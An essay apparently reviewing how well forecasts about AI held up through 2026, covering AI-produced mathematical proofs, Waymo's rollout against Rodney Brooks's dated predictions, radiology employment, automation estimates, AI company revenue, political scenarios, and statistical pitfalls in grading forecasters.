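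First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tested AI on problems that fall between olympiad questions and open conjectures. Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) gave several AI systems ten problems that had come up in the contributors' own research and that people had already solved (*First Proof Second Batch*). In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that for seven of the ten problems, at least one of four systems produced a passing solution. This total combines four systems, so it doesn't show that any one of them could solve seven. But it was hard to reconcile with a large gap between AI performance on set problems and on research problems.

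On August 1 OpenAI announced results on ten open problems. According to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the computing needed to find all ten solutions would have cost customers about $2,000, or about $200 per solution.

A controlled test produced much less impressive results. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 of the unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five models $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. The budget per problem was higher than the average cost of OpenAI's ten successes, so money alone doesn't explain the difference. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that companies announce successes but not failures, which leaves readers without a success rate.

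OpenAI's next release, on October 6, included a rough success rate. OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 open problems, and it published 722 papers on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

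So the model made progress on about 9% of the problems, and fully solved fewer. A skeptic would still have been right to expect failure on a typical open problem. But many forecasting questions are about whether AI will solve any problem on a list, which is much easier than solving a particular one. If an AI had an independent 9% chance of solving each of six problems, it would have a 43% chance of solving at least one. The Millennium problems are harder than most on OpenAI's list, so 43% isn't the real chance of solving one of them, but the calculation shows how a system that usually fails can still produce a famous result.

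Millennium problems were solved that autumn. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution. The same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the Lean proof had 17 million lines. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step.

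The researchers' median was far too late, but these results don't settle every forecast in the table. Mayland took "solved" to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute has accepted a proof, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. By that definition, a proof published in September 2026 can't count by 2027, so his 2% for that year was a sensible forecast about the prize rules. The institute took seven years to accept the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay would push acceptance of the new results past 2030. A forecaster who gave a low probability because of the rules would then receive the same score as one who gave it because they thought AI couldn't have new ideas.

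### Are most of the results counterexamples?

Several early results of 2026 were refutations. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In July Alpöge, using Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. These results suggested that AI might be mainly good at finding counterexamples. If so, the argument about new ideas would still mostly hold, because a program can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many candidates, while a general proof usually has to cover infinitely many cases at once.

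djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, checked this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372. The two counts probably overlap, so they are not fully independent, but neither supports the suspicion.

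According to the same analysis, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were solved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Mathematicians disagree about how original the proofs are. One of the October papers proved that the function in the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Tim Santens had thought such a result "complete science fiction", according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Yet Leech and colleagues say the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and they quote a reader who saw "nothing much" original in it. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems, and called those solutions "deeply creative". In *The Mathocalypse*,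 Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who came to understand the papers would find many new uses for their ideas.

Human mathematicians spend much of their time applying known techniques to problems where nobody had thought to try them. Forecasters who relied on the gap may have been right that models seldom produce unprecedented ideas, but their forecasts failed because many famous problems turned out not to require such ideas.

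### Did any trend point to this?

AI had solved almost no notable open problems by 2024, so extending that record would have given a forecast of almost none and failed to predict these results. The human record was no better as a guide. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of those changes only recorded solutions that were years old.

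The change was hard to measure even as it happened. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked at how fast mathematicians were solving problems on established lists and concluded only that discovery had probably sped up. A clearer sign was the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging help from AI, which rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI. That finding came out on September 18, less than three weeks before the October release.

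METR's time horizons are the closest thing to a usable trend. If the horizon doubles every four months from one hour in March 2025, it reaches about 27 hours in October 2026. If success rates fall with task length as they did for GPT-5, a model with that horizon should succeed 9% of the time on tasks about 16 times as long, or roughly 440 hours (11 weeks of full-time work). With a seven-month doubling time, those tasks would take under three weeks.

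The faster trend therefore made some new mathematics plausible by late 2026, if software tasks are a fair guide to mathematical ones. It would not have made a proof of the Riemann hypothesis plausible, since specialists had spent whole careers on that problem. Human working time may also be a poor measure of such problems, because a short proof can take decades to find if nobody tries the right combination of methods.

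Hassabis came closest on timing. In early 2025 he had said a year and a half, which meant mid-2026, a few months before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Later press reports suggested that Navier–Stokes was the problem he had in mind. He was wrong about which company would get the result first, and he gave no probability that could be scored. He also knew what his researchers were working on. Mayland didn't, but he made Hassabis's remark the biggest factor in his forecast and gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median.

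## Driverless cars, jobs, revenue and politics

A benchmark score depends on a model and a test, but the effects of using AI also depend on regulators, hospitals, insurers, customers and voters, which scaling laws don't include. Driverless cars have one of the longest records of forecasts about AI use, because many companies in the 2010s gave dates for their arrival.

### Driverless cars

A trend supported the companies' optimism. California makes companies report how often a human safety driver takes over from a test car. Google's project, later renamed Waymo, reported about one safety-related takeover per 1,250 miles in 2015 and one per 5,000 miles in 2016. If the rate had kept falling fourfold a year, it would have reached one per 500,000 miles around 2020. American drivers have police-recorded crashes at about that rate, and a takeover is usually much less serious than a crash. But the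 takeover rate hardly changed in 2017, and in 2018 it was still about one per 11,000 miles.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks kept a list of the dates that car and technology companies had given by 2017 for driverless cars. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) reported that 17 of the 23 dates had passed and none of the predictions had come true. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but Brooks counted none at the end of that year.

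On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given date. He argued in the original post that having ideas is easy, turning them into reality is hard, and deploying them at scale is harder still. He later wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid demonstration, that software typically takes another 20 or more to spread, and that hardware takes longer. In 1987, he heard his first talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway.

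Rodney Brooks's rule of thumb, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success*, is that a technology is a long way off if nobody has shown it in a laboratory, and still distant if it exists only as a prototype. This is a causal argument, but it is about engineering and adoption in general, with hardly any mention of neural networks.

| Brooks's 2018 prediction for the US | No earlier than | Outcome |
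|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Driverless rides in a Phoenix suburb from 2019, but no major city before 2021 |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major cities | 2025 | 5 cities at the end of 2025, 14 by September 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 15 metropolitan areas in October 2026 |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Something very close to it in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |

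The scorecard by Brooks (2019) gives 2022 for the first row, although he says he has never changed the dates. The September figure is from Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and the October figure is from Herger (2026), *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concedes that the San Francisco service in the last row looks like what he had described, eight years before his 2032 date. He files it under "hemming and hawing", a category he added in 2025 for achievements that resemble the promised one but have undisclosed human help. Waymo's cars can get guidance from remote staff. But in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he decided to accept services with remote help when judging the 50-city prediction. By the same standard, the San Francisco service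 should count too, which would make his 2032 date too late.

Brooks also seems to have overestimated how much help the cars need. He wrote that remote staff were believed to step in every few miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in 33.3 million miles between July and September 2026, or about one every 206 miles. The figure covers only stops, so it may leave out help given to a moving car. Even rare requests can cause trouble when many come at once. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, and so many cars asked for confirmation that the backlog of requests left cars blocking junctions.

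His 50-city prediction will probably hold, though by a smaller margin than he expected. He declared it correct 18 months early, reasoning that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold to 50. By October, Waymo had already tripled its number of cities and was preparing to enter another dozen.

Waymo's fleet is still tiny. Estimates from August 2025 add up to about 1,840 cars. In *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, DiMauro (2026) puts the total at 4,000 in October 2026, or about one in every 65,000 American cars. DiMauro also reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. If the fleet grew by the same factor over the next 14 months as it did over the last 14, it would have about 8,700 cars by then. Demand may also limit growth. Hubbard reports that Waymo's California rides rose 50% in the year to September 2026, to about 357,000 a week,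 but its cars drove 47.9% of their miles there that quarter without a passenger.

Brooks's predictions were clearly more accurate than the companies', although a "no earlier than" prediction is easier to get right, because it comes true even if the event never happens. In 2018 he predicted that freeways would have no special lanes for driverless cars before 2021. He was right because nobody was building any, and in 2022 he asked whether he deserved credit for that.

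### The same forecaster on deep learning

Brooks had worked on AI for 42 years when he made his predictions, yet he did much worse on neural networks than on cars. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would run stories saying the era of deep learning was over. In January 2021 he generously marked this as correct, mainly because *The Economist* had written that people were starting to understand AI's limits. In the same scorecard he compared GPT-3 to a ouija board and wrote that its rants "will not let it be part of any serious product". ChatGPT, built on a descendant of GPT-3, came out less than two years later.

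He also predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He now counts language models as that next big thing and calls himself lucky on the date, but language models are a form of deep learning. In January 2022 he wrote that the candidates, including the transformer, all seemed to be derivatives of deep learning, and that he would probably have to give himself a bad grade if nothing else came along. By that standard the prediction has not come true so far.

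### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton made the opposite mistake at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

His forecast rested on a trend his own group had started. The best error rate on ImageNet fell from about 15% in 2012 to under 4% in 2015, below the roughly 5% scored by one careful human tester. Medical scans are also images, and hospitals had millions of labelled ones. The forecast about accuracy held up on some narrow tasks. In 2020 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system had beaten radiologists at finding breast cancer in past mammograms.

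Employment of radiologists rose instead. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American residency programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. Regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models by then. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

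Mousa gives three reasons. Many models detect only one condition and do worse at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. Insurers and regulators are wary of letting software report a scan alone. Radiologists spend only about 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on other work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching.

That share limits how much work AI can replace. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44%. If it did the same for all image reading, it would save 16% of a radiologist's time, and a 19% rise in the number of scans would use up the saving. If AI did all the reading, using up the saving would take a 56% rise. Faster and cheaper reading encourages doctors to order more scans, so growth on that scale over a decade is plausible.

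*Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay from the newsletter now called *AI as Normal Technology*, compares such forecasts to the inventor of the typewriter announcing that writers would become obsolete. It argues that technologists see only the visible part of a job. It also points out that machine learning developed in businesses such as advertising, where mistakes do little harm, so its researchers were used to considering a problem solved once they had a good benchmark score.

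### The 47% estimate

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University tried to forecast automation for every occupation at once. *The Future of Employment* (2013) is the source of the claim that 47% of American jobs are at high risk. They did not extrapolate a trend. They built the figure in four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations they felt sure about and labelled each as fully automatable or not, given enough data.
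2. They listed three bottlenecks that computers would struggle with: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence. Nine ratings from a US government database, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, measured how much of each an occupation needs.
3. A statistical model learned how the ratings related to the 70 labels, then gave all 702 occupations in the study a probability of being automatable.
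4. They added up employment in the occupations with a probability above 70%.

The result depends on the cut-off, since another 19% of workers were in occupations with an estimated probability of automation between 30% and 70%. Frey and Osborne said they were estimating what technology could do, perhaps within a decade or two, and not how many jobs would disappear. In their test, the model reproduced expert labels it had not seen, which shows only that the experts were consistent.

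In July 2025 Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft ranked occupations using 200,000 conversations with the company's chatbot. They based the ranking on which work activities people used the chatbot for and how well it did them.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Microsoft's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | Near the top |
| Roofers | 90% | Near the bottom |
| Dishwashers | 77% | Near the bottom |
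| Interpreters and translators | 38% | First |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | Near the top |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | Near the top |

These are some of the starkest disagreements between the two rankings, which agree on much clerical and sales work. Manual jobs were bound to come low in Microsoft's ranking because chatbots can't do physical work, but Brooks's scorecard supports the same conclusion about robots. He sees very slow progress in robot hands, has seen no robot carry a package from a van into a house, and knows of none that can safely help an elderly person out of bed.

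Dexterity remained an obstacle to automation, but creativity largely did not. Frey and Osborne had argued that nobody could state creative values clearly enough to program them. Language models learned from examples instead, so nobody had to state the values. The 2013 study treated dexterity as an obstacle, so the 90% probability of automation it gave roofers is odd. Presumably roofers' low ratings for originality and persuasion outweighed the dexterity their work requires.

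Employment figures fit the newer ordering better, though the effects are small so far. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others since late 2022. Software developers were among the most affected, though Frey and Osborne had given them a 4% chance of automation. Employment of older workers in the same occupations showed no such fall. A Yale study that October found no unusual change in the overall mix of jobs, and in October 2026 Todd still saw no large effect on total employment.

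Taxi drivers, at 89%, may yet prove Frey and Osborne right. Their two decades run until 2033.

### Revenue and public opinion

Revenue forecasts, by contrast, were too low. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast the combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

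Epoch AI found that part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The actual total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to growth, because many respondents expected revenue to keep growing two to three times a year and it grew 4.8-fold. The two errors look about equal, though. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times from the survey's starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $22 billion, which would have been too low by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.9.

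Later forecasts were also too low.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies, end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in AI than occurred, but it underestimated revenue. Todd, who reports the last two comparisons, forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 and now thinks that may be too high. If revenue grew 4.8-fold again, as it did in 2025, it would reach about $146 billion.

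A forecaster who took Brooks's adoption delays as a general rule would have done badly here. But these companies sell software to people who already own computers, so a customer can start paying within minutes, without waiting for a regulator to approve the purchase or a factory to build anything. The $100 billion total is also less than a thousandth of the world economy, so it is compatible with his view that reshaping an economy takes decades.

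The share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem rose only slightly, from about 0.4% in 2024 to 0.625% at the end of 2025. The survey's median forecast was 2%, which missed by about 1.4 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.2. Some respondents who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and fears about safety to cause alarm. But each person polled names only the single biggest problem, so alarm about AI would have raised the figure only if it displaced concerns such as prices or immigration. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a small round number.

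### Politics in two scenarios

Besides its technical successes, Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* was right that by 2023 AI would earn enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million. Nardo sets these against its political and cultural predictions:

- A big surge in AI propaganda. Kokotajlo says there was some, but less than he had feared.
- AI persuasion changing people's political views. He says he was "probably just wrong about this".
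- Censorship and personalised feeds sorting people into bubbles, which did not happen in the way he described.
- The internet splitting into separate ideological versions, one of them for a coalition of Christians. This did not happen.

Each of these predictions started from something AI could do soon afterwards. Language models can write propaganda at almost no cost. The essay went wrong in inferring what people would do with the technology from what it allowed. Making text cheaper to produce does not make more people read it, and people were already ignoring plenty of political persuasion. Splitting the internet would also have required millions of users to leave services where their friends and customers were.

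*AI 2027* also did better on technology than on politics. As Nardo points out, it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The prediction assumed that China's leaders believed they were in a race to superintelligence and would therefore override successful private companies.

### Knowledge of institutions

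Hinton knew neural networks better than almost anyone and was right about them in 2012, but he misjudged hospitals. Brooks, who had shipped robots to factories and homes, correctly predicted how slowly driverless cars would spread but misjudged language models. This suggests that knowledge of engineering, regulation and customers explains much of Brooks's success.

Brooks's record doesn't quite fit the simpler explanation that he doubts most things and was right because progress was slow. He now thinks he was too optimistic about electric cars, robots for the elderly and cities that ban human drivers, so he was not merely picking the latest date he could. His expertise didn't always help him. He did not foresee the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from a total of 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of those launches,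 so it did not have to wait for anyone else to adopt the rocket.

The evidence from politics is weaker, because nobody with deep knowledge of Chinese industrial policy or political persuasion made rival forecasts on the same questions. A forecaster with no expertise would have been right about Chinese centralisation and the ideological internet by assuming no change, much as Tetlock found in other areas of politics. That assumption will eventually fail. Nardo thinks AI politics was dormant only until mid-2026, and lists questions that nobody can answer by extrapolating a trend, such as whether job losses will cause a populist backlash and against whom.

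## How much the record can prove

Most AI forecasts are remembered only because somebody quoted them later, usually after they had failed badly or come true, and nobody counts the unremarkable ones. Rodney Brooks is an exception because he published his predictions in advance and has graded all of them every year.

### Which forecasts people remember

People still quote Yann LeCun's remark about the table because GPT-4 refuted it about a year later. A duller, more accurate remark from 2022 gets no such attention. Whole careers are selected for scrutiny in the same way. Luu graded Zitron in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. In November 2024 Zitron had called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and its operating profit by 20%. Luu also found the reasoning poor, because Zitron had cited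 an outside estimate of Facebook's user numbers instead of Meta's own figures.

Luu also quotes the programmer Michał Zalewski, who says the surest way to build a following is to take strong positions that leave no room for doubt. If he is right, the best-known sceptics are not a fair sample of people who reason from mechanism, and a list of their failures makes the method look worse than it is.

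Extrapolators have famous failures too. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil, who relied on exponential progress, predicted unbounded lifespans by 2011. In an earlier review, Dan Luu gave Kurzweil's predictions a score of 7%. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* explains that the review took its forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. This method still favors famous people, but Luu did not choose them for having been wrong.

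An extrapolator can also choose the successful trend line after seeing the results. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Starting from o1-mini's score of 137, the two rates give about 165 and 149 two years later. But nobody could have extended the 14-point trend in September 2024, because it had only just begun. METR's four-month doubling time is a better case, because METR raised it in advance. However, METR offered it only as an alternative to its main estimate, so it deserves only part of the credit it would get if it had been METR's sole forecast.

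Selection can't explain the low forecasts in Steinhardt's contest and the persuasion tournament, because the forecasters didn't choose the questions and answered them before the outcomes were known. Nor can it explain the results of Farmer and Lafond's test of cost trends, which applied one fixed rule at every date. But a collection of famous quotations can't show that sceptics are usually wrong, because the quotations may have been chosen for being wrong.

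### Dozens of results, a few tests

GPT-4 was behind the 2023 records on both MATH and MMLU, so counting low forecasts on the two benchmarks as separate errors exaggerates the evidence. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, then the average of n results is only as informative as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance of the average is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5 times what it would be if the questions were independent. Dividing 40 by 20.5 gives about 2, so the 40 questions provide about as much information as two independent ones.

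| Number of questions | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The result can't exceed 1/ρ, however many questions there are. A contest organiser who already has ten language benchmarks would learn more from a question about hydrogen prices than from another 30 benchmarks. The value of 0.5 for ρ is only an illustration, and the true correlation surely varies. In the AI Digest survey, forecasts were too low for Cybench and too high for SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that one-year forecasts don't all miss in the same direction.

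The superforecasters in the persuasion tournament gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to what happened on three language benchmarks, and 2.3% to gold at the mathematical olympiad. How strongly this counts against them depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000. If a single advance decided all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, which is far weaker evidence against the superforecasters but still a bad miss.

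The measurements come from few sources. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited public evidence about 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026, and found that METR had produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results. By a standard measure, the evidence was as concentrated as if it had come from 1.85 sources of equal size. METR's results share tasks, scoring rules and a curve-fitting method, so one mistake could affect all of them.

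A stricter count would treat each big advance as one test. Go programs in 2016, language models in 2022–23, reasoning models in 2024–25 and AI mathematics in 2026 all did better than most forecasters expected. If surprises in either direction were equally likely, all four would be on the fast side by chance one time in 16. But this list was chosen in hindsight, and it leaves out driverless cars, which arrived later than expected. There is good evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate language models, but not that they underestimate AI in general.

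### 2,218 claims graded by machine

Few pundits attach probabilities or deadlines to their claims, so a grader has to decide what each claim meant and whether it came true. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) used language models for this. The models extracted 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022 and scored them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026.

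Claude and ChatGPT worked separately, and the project then reconciled their results. In a discussion copied on Frontpage, davegoldblatt explained that Claude had scored the claims by its own judgment, without recording reasons or sources. ChatGPT did a more cautious check, comparing 164 broader themes with AI companies' documentation. No person verified the verdicts.

More of Marcus's checkable claims were right than wrong. He did best when he pointed to a specific technical fault. Claude rated 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41% of 63 claims about an investment bubble as contradicted. His claims that deep learning was hitting a wall did worst, and he made more of them as the evidence against them grew.

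A count like this differs from a forecasting score because many of the claims are not forecasts. Commenters on Frontpage found that one "supported" claim was "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Repetition also distorts the count. Suppose a writer says every week for a year that chatbots still make mistakes, and says once that progress is about to stop. If progress continues, the writer is right 52 times out of 53, or 98% of the time, but has misled readers who wanted to know what would happen next. A Brier score would at least require a probability for each claim, and a contest would include each question only once.

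Verdicts on forecasts without a deadline also depend on the grading date. In March the expected crash had not come. On November 5, Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped", and the next day he put the market losses at $2.5 trillion. A grader working in December might move some bubble claims from "contradicted" to "supported".

Models also often grade the same claim differently. The fact-checking company Lenz asked five leading models to rate 1,000 claims as true, mostly true, misleading or false, and all five agreed on only 33% of them. If each claim has one correct rating, the disagreements mean that at least a quarter of the individual ratings were wrong, even if the most common rating was always right. The claims were not Marcus's, so the error rate for his could be higher or lower.

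The percentages in the Marcus project are therefore weak evidence, but the broad pattern matches the rest of Marcus's record, in which he has been more accurate about AI's unreliability than about its pace of progress.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, makes about ten predictions in each edition and grades them in the next. It never edits the original wording, and it publishes a reason for each verdict. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses.

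The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partials count as half, and 67% if they count as full hits. For the ten predictions made in 2025, the range is much wider, from 20% to 70%, because five were partials. The report advises readers to treat partials with suspicion.

Even an undisputed hit rate would be hard to interpret without probabilities. Getting half of the predictions right is impressive if each event seemed 20% likely and poor if each seemed 80% likely. The State of AI Report says that most of its predictions were about unlikely events, which is plausible, but it gave no probabilities for them. Many of its misses were right about the direction but too early. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but that happened only later.

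In an analysis of its predictions up to 2024, the report scored 75% on the AI industry and 38% on geopolitics, with half credit for partially correct predictions. The low geopolitics score agrees with the poor political predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* and *AI 2027*, but it is based on only four predictions. Changing one of them from a miss to a hit would raise the score to 63%.

Kurzweil's record shows how much the choice of grader can matter. His admirers cite an accuracy of 86%. The outside assessors in *Assessing Kurzweil* judged about 30% of his predictions true and slightly more than 10% impossible to decide, and concluded that he was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". Luu put the accuracy of the predictions behind the 86% figure at 7%, though *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* says its writer would have graded track records quite differently. Most differences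 between forecasting methods are small compared with that disagreement. Marcus's grading of his own 2025 predictions also calls for caution. Grades are much more reliable for forecasts of a benchmark score, a company's revenue or the number of cities with driverless taxis, because the grader has little to interpret.

### Errors in the measurements

Numbers can also be wrong, or change meaning when a test changes. Seven systems in Costa's audit had results on both METR's original tasks and the larger set introduced in January 2026. Each doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones. On a logarithmic scale, that is a slope of 1.21 (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A slope of 1 would mean that the horizon grew at the same rate on both sets.

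The new tasks therefore make progress look about 20% faster. Dividing METR's old doubling times by 1.21 gives 137 days instead of 165 for models since 2023, and 90 days instead of 109 for models since 2024. METR's new figures were 131 and 89 days, so the change of tasks accounts for nearly all of the difference between the old and new figures. The acceleration also appears on the original tasks alone, so the change of tasks doesn't account for it.

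Seven systems are too few to measure the difference precisely. Costa calculates that they could reliably reveal a change in slope of around 25%, but that detecting a 10% change would take about 31. The audit also found that only seven of its 62 systems had both a METR horizon and a public estimate of training compute. Outsiders therefore can't determine how much of the growth in horizons came from bigger training runs, and have to extrapolate by date instead.

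FrontierMath had a more basic fault in that many of its problems contained errors. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), early human reviews suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and by June the figure was 42%. Mantell and Stewart report that after the corrections, all models scored higher but ranked in much the same order.

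A faulty answer key makes progress look slower. Suppose nobody can get credit for 42% of the problems. A model family whose true success rate rises from 10% to 90% will appear to go from 6% to 52%. In log-odds, the recorded gain is 2.9 instead of 4.4. A third of the progress is hidden until someone corrects the answers, and then it appears all at once.

In one example from Digital Applied, GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the hardest tier before the correction and 72.5% afterwards. The old version of that tier had 48 private problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, so 35% is 17 correct answers. The new version has about 41, so 72.5% is about 30. But Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in this tier and removed seven. Even if GPT-5.5 gained a correct answer on every corrected problem, its total would rise only to 29, so some of the increase probably came from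 differences between the two runs.

These errors strengthen the finding that most forecasters expected too little of AI in mathematics, because the models of 2025 were better than their scores indicated. They also make precise claims about the speed of progress less reliable, because a trend line that runs through June 2026 reflects both better models and a corrected answer key. So many of the original answers were wrong that AI might never have passed 90% on that version, a the score most experts did not expect by 2030. The experts presumably assumed that the answers were right, so it seems fair to judge their forecasts by the corrected test.

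### A period of rising investment

Investment in AI has grown almost continuously since 2012, which favours forecasters who extrapolate upward trends. Mantell and Stewart report that computing infrastructure made up about 1.5% of American GDP in early 2026, compared with an average of about 0.7% from 2015 to 2022. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Forecasters who extrapolated benchmark trends in those years were also assuming, often without saying so, that the investment would continue.

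Spending on AI can't grow at that sort of rate for long. AI data centres and equipment alone accounted for about 0.8% of GDP. If that share doubled every year, it would pass 6% in three years and reach 100% in seven.

Spending doesn't guarantee rapid progress, though. Companies also spent heavily on driverless cars, but Waymo's rate of safety takeovers no longer fell quickly after 2016. The case for extrapolation also has support from outside the AI boom. Farmer and Lafond tested it on decades of data from other technologies, though only on those whose costs had clearly fallen. A slump would also affect a scaling law less than a trend over time, because a scaling law doesn't include time as a variable.

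Deep learning has not been through a long fall in investment, so nobody knows how METR's trend or Epoch AI's index would behave in one. The closest thing to a test came between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI apparently failed to scale up pre-training but reinforcement learning kept its models' task scores rising.
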